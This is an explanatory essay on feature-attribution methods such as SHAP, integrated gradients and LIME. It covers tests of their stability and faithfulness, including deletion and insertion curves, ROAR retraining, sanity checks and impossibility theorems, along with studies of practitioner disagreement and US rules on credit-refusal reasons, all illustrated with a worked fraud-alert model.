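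Averages over a limited number of models are almost never exactly equal, so DASH also needs a rule for declaring ties. The paper uses

Z = |D̄| / (s/√M),

where D̄ is the average difference between two features' scores over M models and s is the standard deviation of that difference. A value below 1.96 counts as a tie. This rule would probably have prevented the unwarranted order in the toy problem. If the scores of x₁ and x₂ varied independently across the five networks, Z would be about 1.7.

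A value below 1.96 doesn't prove that two features are equally important, since using more models might reveal a difference. On breast-cancer data, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48%, close to the 50% expected by chance. With averages over 25 models, the rate was still 29.8%, and the paper estimates that it would take about 120 models to bring it below 5%.

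### From global importance to one decision

The theorem is about global importance, measured by the average absolute SHAP value over many inputs, but its proof does not depend on that measure. The same argument works if φⱼ(f) is the absolute score of feature j on one instance, provided that two good models rank the features differently for that instance.

The symmetry argument guarantees such a disagreement only when the instance's values for the two features are equal. Swapping a model's inputs gives feature k the score that j would have had in the original model if those values had been swapped. For example, take the linear models 0.6·xⱼ + 0.4·xₖ and 0.4·xⱼ + 0.6·xₖ, with both features averaging 0. At (1, 1), the first model gives j and k scores of 0.6 and 0.4, and the second gives 0.4 and 0.6, so the order reverses. At (10, 0.1), the scores are 6 and 0.04 in the first model and 4 and 0.06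 in the second, so both models rank j first.

Strongly correlated features on the same scale usually have similar values, so the problem will affect many individual decisions. For example, location and device are both 1 on the flagged payment, and g and g′ rank them in opposite orders. But an instance with unusual values can have a firm ranking even when the global ranking is a tie.

Caraker and colleagues argue that local rankings are on average at least as unstable as global ones, because averaging over instances reduces the noise in the scores without changing the gap between features. But the gap can change a lot. In the linear example, the scores at (10, 0.1), averaged over the two models, are 5 and 0.05, while the global scores are equal. A global test therefore can't show whether the ranking for a particular decision is stable.

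### Does only the deployed model matter?

A customer may only want to know why the bank's model stopped a payment, not what some other model would have done. The theorem doesn't rule out such an explanation, because a ranking that only has to be faithful to one model can also order every pair of features, unless two scores are exactly equal. Caraker and colleagues accept this distinction and recommend that people debugging a deployed model look at its own SHAP values, along with a warning about instability.

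The reply is right when the question is what the system did. If the bank uses g, the customer needs to know that location alone is enough to trigger an alert, which the comparisons shared by f, g and g′ leave out.

It also weakens one of the paper's practical claims. In the United States, lenders must state the main reasons for refusing credit. Caraker and colleagues describe a lender whose stated reason is low income when its model is trained with one random seed and a high debt-to-income ratio when it is trained with another. They consider this a compliance risk and suggest giving both reasons. But if the model that made the decision relied on income, a notice that lists income is accurate, and adding the debt-to-income ratio could give the applicant a reason that hardly affected the decision. The applicant could fairly object that a random seed determined the reason, but the objection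 would be to how the lender chose its model.

The reply fails when people use the ranking to learn about something other than the deployed model. Laberge and colleagues want to learn about the process that generated the data, and a comparison of two features is weak evidence about that process if another good model reverses it. The reply also fails when people use the ranking to decide what to change before a future application. An applicant who spends a year raising their income because it ranked first may then face a retrained model that gives more weight to debt.

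## Testing a ranking against the model

A stable ranking can still misdescribe the model. We usually can't compare it with the true ranking, because nobody knows what that is. Even for the fraud model, where we know the whole formula, the order of the features depends on what "contribution" means. Researchers therefore test rankings indirectly, by working out what the model should do if the ranking is right and checking whether it does. They call this agreement faithfulness.

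The result depends on what one expects the model to do when features are removed. Suppose one explanation of the flagged payment (1, 1, 1, 1) selects location and device as the top two features, and another selects location and amount. Two common measures, which Jay DeYoung and colleagues codified for text models in 2020, can compare them. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's output when the selected features are removed, and a larger drop is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the selected features remain, and a smaller drop is better.

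| Selected features | Drop when removed | Drop when only these remain |
|---|---|---|
| Location and device | 6 | 5 |
| Location and amount | 10 | 7 |

Comprehensiveness favours location and amount, while sufficiency favours location and device. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such reversals are possible between any two of three standard measures. They argue that the measures conflict because faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. An explanation must describe the model accurately, but it can be unclear what a list of scores describes. One reader may take the top features to be those the output depends on, and another may take them to be those sufficient to produce it.

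### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the most widely used tests, along with a random-masking method. The deletion test removes all the features one at a time, from highest-ranked to lowest, and records the output after each removal. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts from an empty input and restores the features in the same order, so a larger area is better.

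The table shows the deletion test for two rankings of the flagged payment, with removed features set to 0.

| Features removed | Location, device, amount, night-time | Amount, location, device, night-time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 11 |
| 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 22 | 20 |

After one removal, the ranking that starts with location is ahead. Removing location lowers the score to 5, which stops the alert, while removing the amount leaves it at 7. Over the whole curve, however, the ranking that starts with the amount does better because its scores have the smaller sum. The ranking that starts with location would be ahead again if the summary gave the first removal more than twice the weight of the second. Someone who cares about the alert and someone who cares about the score could reasonably choose different summaries.

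The order location, amount, night-time, device does better on this test than either ranking, with a sum of only 17, because removing device has no effect once location is gone. The test therefore favors a ranking with location first and device last, although the model treats the two identically. Insertion instead favors the ranking that starts with the amount, which has a sum of 29, compared with 20 for the order above.

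Deletion and insertion also differ on real image models. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that concentrated maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion, so its own method scored best on deletion and RISE scored best on insertion. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) noted that the first few steps largely determine both scores. Both papers preferred deletion because it starts from the real image, whereas insertion starts from an artificial one.

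The test result also depends on what replaces the removed pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deletion but a blurred image for insertion, because restoring an oval patch on a blank background might lead a classifier to predict a balloon. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and found that the order of the methods on the deletion test changed greatly depending on the replacement used.

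They prove that this happens even for linear models. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by its coefficient times its value, so gradient times input does best. Adding random noise from a fixed range changes the output in proportion to the coefficient alone, so the plain gradient does best. In the earlier investor example, setting features to zero would rank the $20,000 investment first, while adding noise would rank the $500 one first.

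Insertion ranked methods more consistently across 11 replacements, but Picard and colleagues think this consistency is misleading. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data, as measured by the network's internal features, while most of the deletion score came from images more like the training data. Insertion may therefore mostly give high scores to methods that quickly make a strange image look normal again.

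A generative model could fill the gaps with realistic content, but this can put back what the test is meant to remove. If a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it, the generator may replace the snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues instead construct an image that produces zero activity in the network's next-to-last layer, and use its pixels as the replacement. Their image removed information more effectively than the standard replacements and stayed closer to the training data, but each model needs a new one.

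In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) trained a network, Ra-NEM, to produce rankings that do well on these curves. They compared nine methods on four image classifiers, scoring each by the insertion area minus the deletion area. Ra-NEM had the highest average, 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for integrated gradients. It came first on three classifiers but fifth on VGG16, where RISE won by 0.139. When they compared these three methods on one classifier, the order was the same whichever of three replacements was used, so the instability that Picard and colleagues found doesn't affect every comparison.

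Ra-NEM's lead shows that one can optimise the curves directly, but it is weak evidence that its rankings are right in any other sense. As Møller and colleagues acknowledge, a single ranking can contain the best set of every size only if each best set includes the next smaller one. The best sets for the flagged payment don't meet this condition.

A high insertion score can also be misleading, because the network might reach the same answer from a masked image using different internal features. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) therefore checks whether the score still depends on the internal features that supported the original prediction.

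### Retraining after removal

When a model's accuracy falls after pixels are removed, it may be because information was lost or because the altered images are unlike those the model was trained on. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) separated these causes by training new networks on altered images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the fall came from the unfamiliarity of the images.

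Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), has four steps:

1. Use the attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images and measure their accuracy.
4. Compare the result with removing the same number of random pixels. A larger fall in accuracy means a better ranking.

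Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals as it works backward through the model) did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient estimate, despite needing more computation. Only two related methods clearly beat a random ranking. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

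However, ROAR tests the data as much as the model, because the retrained network can learn to use information that the original ignored. The fraud model g, for example, uses location but not device. Removing location from every payment destroys most of what g uses. But location and device always have the same value in the bank's data, so a retrained model can use device instead, and its accuracy may not fall. ROAR would then rate location as unimportant, even though g can't raise an alert without it. Hooker and colleagues recognised the problem of redundant features and recommended testing several levels of removal to find where the last copy of the information disappears.

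*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) found another reason for the poor results. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest signed scores first, which leaves pixels with strongly negative scores in place. Those pixels often belong to the object. For example, a shape may support the correct class slightly and a rival class strongly, so it lowers the probability of the correct class. A retrained network can still use that shape to recognise the object, which makes the ranking look worse than it is.

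One remedy is to remove pixels by the absolute value of their scores. Another is to keep the highest-ranked pixels, remove the rest and measure how much accuracy remains. Cai and colleagues also replace full retraining with briefly training only the model's final classification layer, which is about 100 times as fast and leaves most of the explained model unchanged.

On three small image data sets, gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all scored worse than random under ordinary ROAR. When the researchers kept the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, integrated gradients came first on all three. They then tested two ImageNet classifiers, a convolutional network (ResNet50) and a transformer (SwinT). The table shows the area between the accuracy curves for keeping and removing the top-ranked pixels, so higher is better.

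| Method | ResNet50 | SwinT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient times input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected gradients | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Integrated gradients with noise | 30.07 | 30.05 |

Integrated gradients did well on ResNet50 but was close to random on SwinT, possibly because effects cancel along its straight path. For f = (x₁ − x₂)² at (1, 1), with a reference of zeros, the two features are equal at every point on the path, so both score 0, even though changing either one alone would change the output. Adding noise moves the path off this line, which may be why the noisy version did much better.

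Cai and colleagues expected integrated gradients to succeed on theoretical grounds, so they take its earlier success as a sign that their test works. This argument is partly circular, since integrated gradients uses the same reference value that the test uses to remove pixels. Its failure on SwinT is more convincing because the test, if anything, favoured the method.

Retraining has other biases too. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and a related test, ROAD, favour blurry attribution maps.

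### Randomising the model's weights

A ranking that explains a model should change when the model changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, describes two tests of this. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once, progressively through the layers, or in one layer at a time, and compares the new attribution maps with the originals. The second compares the original maps with those of a network trained on shuffled labels.

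If the fraud model's weights were random, for instance, a ranking that still put location first because foreign payments are rare would describe the data, not the model. Guided backpropagation failed similarly. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), its maps did not depend on the model's parameters or training data, even though it had done well on other measures. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) says that only two of the tested methods fully passed, and that numerical comparisons sometimes found differences between maps that looked very similar.

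*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that whether a method fails this test depends on the images and the task. If each picture contains one central object, a method may highlight that object for both a trained network and a random one. When the pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer either.

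Passing doesn't show much either, because a program that gave every pixel a new random score each time would pass easily. Its rankings before and after the change would be unrelated. Ra-NEM's correlation of 0.051 between the two rankings therefore shows that its ranking didn't stay much the same after the change, but it isn't evidence that the pixels were in the right order.

### Models with a known answer

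Another approach is to explain a model whose workings are known, most simply by generating data in which only some features matter. Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, of which only 4 carried information about the outcome, and tested a ranking that put the 12 useless features first. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, which made this terrible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they began removing the useful features.

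Like the original LIME experiments, tests with planted features don't show whether a method ranks the useful features correctly. They can also favour one side of the dispute over dependent features. If the useless feature is a copy of a useful one, conditional replacement gives it credit by design and would fail the test.

Decision trees offer more detail because their paths show which features they check before giving an answer. *Evaluating Local Model-Agnostic Explanations of Learning to Rank Models with Decision Paths* (Akhavan Rahnama and Bütepage, 2022) uses these paths to test two surrogate methods, LIRME and EXS, on models that order search results. It defines each feature's correct contribution in two ways, by the changes in the tree's average output at the splits that use the feature and by how often the feature appears on the path.

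Which method does better can depend on the version used. For one document, EXS had a rank correlation of 0.49 with the first version, compared with 0.40 for LIRME. With the second version, the correlation was 0.30 for EXS and 0.39 for LIRME. Across the whole test set, EXS was more accurate for single trees and LIRME for a model that combined many trees. Both methods had poor rank correlations.

Knowing the whole model therefore doesn't give a neutral answer. The first version uses the same rule as the Saabas method, which can lower a feature's rank when its effect on the output grows. The second gives equal credit to two features that each appear once, even if one changes the output much more. A known-answer test is most convincing when the model is additive and the reference is fixed, because most definitions of contribution then agree.

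### Why different tests have different winners

Many tests compare a feature's score with the effect of removing it, which puts gradients at a disadvantage. Suppose a linear model has a slope of 2 for a feature that is −1 in the instance and 0 in the reference. The gradient is correctly positive, since increasing the feature raises the output. But removing the feature also increases it, from −1 to 0, so the output rises by 2. The gradient therefore fails the test, in which removing a feature with a positive score should lower the output.

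Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, correct for this by accounting for the sign of the score and the direction in which the feature moved. They tested 4,744 explanations of models for credit data and photographs of skin lesions. On the ordinary test, methods that use a reference did best, and the gradient did little better than random scores, even for linear models. With the correction, the gradient did best on the linear models. DeepLIFT combined with SHAP often did worse than random scores on the linear credit model. The correction was less effective for images, possibly because the test changes many pixels at once and has to add up their directions.

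The corrected test is meant to replace infidelity, which is the average squared difference between the change in output predicted from the scores and the actual change, taken over many random alterations. Infidelity needed 640 model evaluations per image for a reliable result, while the new test needed 40 and used no randomness. The two tests generally agreed, but they disagreed about LIME's settings for one neural network.

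Which method scores better on infidelity also depends on how the test alters the features. For tiny reductions in the flagged payment's features, the gradient, (6, 6, 0, 1), predicts the change exactly. If the test sets all four features to 0, the gradient predicts a drop of 13 points, while the Shapley values, (3, 3, 4, 1), correctly predict a drop of 11.

Text models show a similar split. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared scores for single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer phrases. They used two language models on two tasks that involve comparing two texts, such as a claim and its evidence. To keep the comparison fair, they removed or kept the same number of tokens for each type of explanation.

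Single tokens were best on comprehensiveness in 7 of 12 comparisons, and phrase pairs were best on sufficiency in 7 of 12. Sun and colleagues suggest that phrases include extra words that the prediction doesn't depend on but that make the remaining text more coherent. Phrase pairs also agreed better with human annotations and usually helped another model most in learning to predict the original model's answers, but no type was best on every measure.

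| Test | What was tested | Best results |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion minus deletion | Four image classifiers | Ra-NEM on three, RISE on one |
| Keeping or removing top pixels, then retraining the last layer | ResNet50 and SwinT | Integrated gradients with noise |
| Ordinary deletion | Credit and skin-lesion models | Methods that use a reference |
| Deletion corrected for direction | Linear credit and skin-lesion models | Gradient |
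| Comprehensiveness | Two language models | Single tokens |
| Sufficiency | Two language models | Phrase pairs |

Recent papers on other tasks report similar conflicts. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026), which explains models that outline objects in images, a method based on altering regions did best on deletion and a gradient method did best on insertion. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) proposes a method that spreads credit over many words. This method did slightly worse on insertion, which the paper attributes to small amounts of noise changing the order of words with similar scores. It did better on measures that use the size of the scores as well as their order.

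A method can win partly because it shares an assumption with the test, as with Ra-NEM and integrated gradients. In the extreme case, a test checks only whether the scores sum to the difference in output, and Sarpong and Commey note that every complete method passes it trivially. A win is therefore stronger evidence when the method and the test were designed separately, while shared assumptions make a loss more informative.

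## What a reader may conclude from a ranking

People who use these methods at work mostly read the top of the list. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-one said the most critical information in an explanation was the set of top features, usually the first 5 to 10, and 18 also looked carefully at their order. Nineteen checked the signs, and 16 compared particular features, such as salary and credit score. But 24 of the 25 thought the values were not comparable across methods.

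Twenty-two of them almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. The right conclusion to draw from a disagreement depends on whether the methods measured the same thing.

### How much the methods disagree

The researchers based six measures on these reading habits. The first four compare two top-k sets, and the last two compare features that the user selects.

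| Measure | What it calculates |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k that appears in both sets |
| Rank agreement | Share that appears in both sets at the same position |
| Sign agreement | Share that appears in both sets with the same sign |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that appears in both sets with the same position and sign |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's ρ |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs that have the same order in both lists |

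Two random rankings of d features have, on average, a feature agreement of k/d, a rank agreement of 1/d and a pairwise rank agreement of ½. One of the data sets, COMPAS, describes criminal defendants with seven features, and the researchers used k = 5. For random rankings of these features, feature agreement would therefore average 0.71 and rank agreement 0.14.

One study compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data, which has 20 features. For a model that sorted news by topic, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words.

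For images, LIME and KernelSHAP scored the same large regions and had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001. The difference in size between regions and pixels may explain part of this gap, but the two comparisons also involved different methods.

On the tabular data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients. Each method in the first pair disagreed strongly with both methods in the second. This is expected, since the first two measure slopes and the other two measure something closer to contributions. The researchers used enough samples for the scores to settle, so sampling noise probably explains little of the disagreement.

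Agreement also depends on how many features one compares. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, explained a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They selected words that scored higher than both their neighbours and above the sentence's average, rather than a fixed number of words. On average, they selected 4.5 words for a version of SHAP and 7.3 for integrated gradients.

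Choosing k this way raised the agreement of gradient times input with the other methods by 0.10 compared with k = 1, but by only 0.01 compared with k = 5. For integrated gradients, agreement rose by at most 0.04, and neither method improved over larger fixed values of k. The attribution scores themselves did not change. This selection also drops a high-scoring word if the word next to it scores higher, so the selected words are not quite a top-k set.

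### How practitioners choose between explanations

*The Disagreement Problem* also includes a study of how people resolve these conflicts. The paper gives the number of participants as 24 in its introduction and 25 in its detailed account, which lists 13 who worked or studied at universities and 12 who worked in industry. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for predictions about COMPAS defendants. Participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of their answers.

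When two explanations disagreed, participants could choose either one or answer "it depends". They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in only 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method in general, such as its theory or how recent it was. In another third, they said that one explanation matched their intuition better, and in 23%, that LIME or SHAP suited tabular data.

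Choosing between rankings by intuition is risky, because people often want an explanation in order to find out whether a model does something unexpected. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to sensitive features such as age and race, which could be a sign of biased data. If a model does rely on race, a reader who prefers the more reasonable-looking list would miss the problem.

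The paper's best-known figure is that 86% of the practitioners who had met disagreements between explanations in their own work (12 of 14) resolved them with arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve them. Seven had personal rules, such as using a favourite method, and five had no clear approach. The other two suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but few of these people had a method for deciding which explanation to use.

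### Six rankings of one payment

The table collects the scores for the flagged payment, (1, 1, 1, 1), with the question that each row answers.

| Method | Location | Device | Amount | Night-time | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one feature | 6 | 6 | 4 | 1 | How far would the score fall if only this feature were 0? |
| Adding one feature to zeros | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | How far would this feature alone raise a score of 0? |
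| Gradient | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 | How fast does the score respond to a tiny change in this feature? |
| Shapley values or integrated gradients, zero reference | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | What is this feature's share of the 11 points above a payment of all zeros? |
| Shapley values, uniform reference | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | What is its share of the 6.5 points above the average for random feature values? |
| Shapley values for the sufficiency game | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | What is its share in guaranteeing the alert? |

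The amount ranks first in two rows, third in two others, last in the gradient row and joint last in the final row. The tie between location and device is the only comparison that is the same in every row.

All six rows are correct, but the gradient row and the row for adding one feature rank every untied pair of features in opposite orders, so their rank correlation is −1, the lowest possible value. An analyst who saw only that number might conclude that at least one method had failed.

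### Different questions and actual errors

To tell whether a disagreement between rankings involves an error, one first has to compare methods that aim at the same quantity, using the same output, reference, treatment of absent features and units. Any remaining difference on the same model must come from how the methods compute or approximate that quantity.

For example, integrated gradients with only five steps ranked location above the amount on the flagged payment, an error that more steps corrected. But no number of steps would turn the gradient's ranking into the Shapley ranking, because those two methods answer different questions. (Rankings that change when someone retrains the model are a separate problem, since each may be right about its own model.)

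*The Disagreement Problem* suggests that methods may disagree more on complex models because they produce "differently false explanations". A more complex model can also increase disagreement when every method is exact, as in the fraud alert. If the fraud model were linear, with no constant term, the first four rows of the table would be identical for this payment. They differ because location and device interact and the effect of the amount saturates.

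Some researchers try to resolve disagreements between explanations by combining them. Aswani and Shetty (2024), in *Explainable News Summarization*, describe a method by Roy and colleagues that merges LIME and SHAP rankings and gives more weight to features that both select. This makes sense if the two are noisy estimates of the same quantity, but if they measure different things, the combined ranking may have no clear meaning. For example, averaging the gradient with the row for adding one feature gives (3, 3, 2, 1), which ranks location and device first, but it is hard to say what those numbers measure.

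Another approach divides the inputs into regions where the model is simpler. Aswani and Shetty build on a 2024 method by Laberge and colleagues, which looks for regions where a model is additive. In the fraud model, one such region contains payments with x₁ + x₂ above 1 and x₃ above 0.5, where

f = 6x₁ + 6x₂ + x₄ − 2.

Removal, addition, Shapley values and integrated gradients all give the flagged payment's features scores of (1.2, 1.2, 0, 0.2) if the reference for every feature is 0.8. The gradient ranks the features in the same order. The methods agree because this reference narrows the question to why the payment scored 11 when a similar, already suspicious payment scored 8.4.

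Aswani and Shetty compared four methods for explaining news summaries, using 500 articles from each of two collections, and found significant disagreement about which sentences mattered. They then divided each article into segments of related content and summarised and explained each segment separately, which significantly reduced the disagreement. But a summary of one segment is a different output from a summary of the whole article. Each segment also has fewer sentences to rank, which by itself can raise some measures of agreement.

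### Inferring the effect of a small change

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients can't generally predict what would happen if a feature changed, though many people want to use rankings for this.

Their theorem concerns someone who sees the attribution scores and has to choose between two descriptions of the model near the instance. For example, the output might rise as a feature increases, or it might fall. The person follows some rule that turns the scores into an answer, possibly with the help of a coin. Specificity is the rule's lowest probability of being right over all the models that fit the first description. Sensitivity is its lowest probability of being right over all those that fit the second. For any complete and linear attribution method, the theorem states that

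specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Someone who ignores the scores gets ½ + ½ = 1 by flipping a coin, or 1 + 0 = 1 by always giving the first answer. "No better than random guessing" therefore means that no rule based on the scores has a better worst-case guarantee than these two strategies. It doesn't mean such a rule will be wrong half the time on the models people actually train.

A method is linear, in the paper's sense, if it treats each term of an additive model separately, so that a feature gets the score its own term would get alone. Integrated gradients and the marginal version of SHAP are both complete and linear. The theorem also makes two assumptions:

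- The feature can take values on both sides of its current value, and the reference has some chance of lying outside the small neighbourhood that the question is about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the instance with different piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere.

ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption, but linear models don't, because a linear model has the same slope everywhere.

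The amount on the flagged payment shows how the proof works. With a zero reference, the amount's score is the value of its term at 1 minus the value at 0. The table shows three replacements for that term, with the rest of the fraud model unchanged.

| Term for the amount | Just below x₃ = 1 | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|
| 4·min(1, 2x₃) | Flat | 4 |
| 4x₃ | Rises by 4 per unit | 4 |
| min(8x₃, 12 − 8x₃) | Falls by 8 per unit | 4 |
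| 4 | Flat | 0 |

In the actual model, the amount scores 4 although a small change in it does nothing. In the next two models, it also scores 4, but the output rises with the amount in one and falls in the other. The payment's output is 11 and the other features' scores are the same in all three, so a rule that sees only the scores can't tell these models apart. The fourth term is flat near 1, like the first, but has a score of 0. (The amount can't exceed 1 here, so this example looks only at smaller values.)

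The general proof uses the same freedom. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for any behaviour near the instance and any score, the class contains a model with both. Two models can therefore have the same score but behave differently near the instance.

Simple models can also cause errors on average. Take f = ax² − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. Suppose the references average 0 and their squares average 0.6. The slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1, but completeness gives a score of 0.4a − 1. The signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which is about 30% of the time. This is a special case of a result in the paper.

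The gradient does better when the question is about a sufficiently small change. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can then perfectly distinguish models whose output responds noticeably from those whose output barely responds. The theorem still applies to complete and linear methods for this question.

### Experiments on eight data sets

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether these problems occur in trained networks. They used five tabular data sets, on wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone, and three image collections. For each, they trained 10 networks and explained 20 test examples per network. They then used the scores for two tasks:

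- For recourse, they predicted whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output more.
- For spurious features, they predicted whether the output was unusually sensitive to a feature.

The correct answers came from changing each feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and running the network. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was close to random on images.

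The recourse test was unnecessarily hard on SHAP and integrated gradients, because its rule took a high enough score for a feature to mean that the output would rise with that feature. In a linear model, a feature whose value is below the reference has a score with the opposite sign to its slope. A fairer rule would allow for this, as Iselborn and colleagues did in their own test. The reversed signs may also help explain why integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the reference, since no value in the data can then be below it. The theorem doesn't have this weakness, because it covers every rule, including those that use the instance and the reference.

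The experiments are good evidence against using these scores directly to decide which way to change a feature. They don't test whether the scores correctly divide the difference between the output and the reference.

Researchers sometimes use the scores to predict the effect of a change. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. That conclusion may be true, but it doesn't follow from the Shapley values alone.

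### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely, then answering it by running the model on changed inputs. To check whether a model responds to a feature, one can run it with random values of that feature near the current one and see whether the output changes. If there is a known limit on how steeply the model's output can change, each extra run reduces the chance of missing an effect of a given size by a constant factor.

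Testing the effect of changing one feature can take only a few runs of the model. If the bank lowers the amount on the flagged payment from 1 to 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, the outputs are 11, 11, 9 and 7, so the alert fires every time. These four runs are more useful to someone considering a smaller payment than any row of the comparison table.

The number of model runs needed to test features grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. In one example, a watermark covers 10 pixels. Under the researchers' assumptions, detecting a 1% change in the output from a 5% change in those pixels takes about 20,000 runs for a success rate above 90%. A ranking can still help by suggesting which features to try first, provided the user then tests them.

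### Reasons for refusing credit

American credit law requires lenders to send refused applicants a kind of ranking. The current text of Regulation B, *12 CFR Part 1002*, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the statement of reasons for a refusal to be specific and to indicate the "principal reason(s)". A lender can't simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

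The CFPB changed other parts of Regulation B in 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's analysis, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a rule that took effect on July 21 removed the test for policies with discriminatory effects, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special-purpose credit programmes. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that two organisations challenged these changes in court on October 29. A separate rule in May ended the collection of data on reasons for denying small-business loans. The CFPB's summary of the year's changes doesn't mention any change to the notices that applicants receive.

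As of late 2025, the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, did not require a fixed number of reasons but advised that more than four were unlikely to help the applicant. A notice is therefore usually a top-k set with k no larger than four. The notice doesn't have to explain the direction of an effect, so "length of residence" is enough.

For credit-scoring systems, the commentary names two acceptable methods. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average and select the factors with the largest shortfalls. One uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the minimum passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

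Suppose an invented lender requires 60 points and refuses an applicant who has 40.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the minimum | Shortfall | Average for all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12 | 17 | 5 | 28 | 16 |
| Payment history | 20 | 32 | 12 | 33 | 13 |
| Time in job | 8 | 11 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 20 | 75 | 35 |

Payment history ranks first with the first reference and income with the second. If the lender gave only one reason, that reason would depend on which reference it used, and the regulation allows both. Because the scoring system is additive, the shortfalls are also the applicant's Shapley values with the signs reversed, and they sum to the difference in total points.

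The first reference shows how the applicant differed from people who barely qualified, which comes closer to explaining why this application failed. But neither list is a plan for getting approved. Raising the applicant's income points to the average for people who barely qualified would add only 5 points, and the applicant needs 20.

The commentary is also relevant to the dispute over dependent features because it requires the reasons to relate only to factors that the system scored. Conditional Shapley values can give credit to a column that the model ignores, so a lender that used them could name a reason that played no part in the model's calculation. Marginal values avoid this particular error.

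The law also distinguishes between a score and a decision. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires lenders to disclose the key factors that lowered a credit score they used, but under the commentary, this disclosure doesn't replace the reasons for refusing credit. A lender that automatically refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy, for instance, must give the bankruptcy as the reason when it applies that rule. Whatever contributed most to the score, the bankruptcy guarantees the refusal by itself, like a sufficient set with one member.

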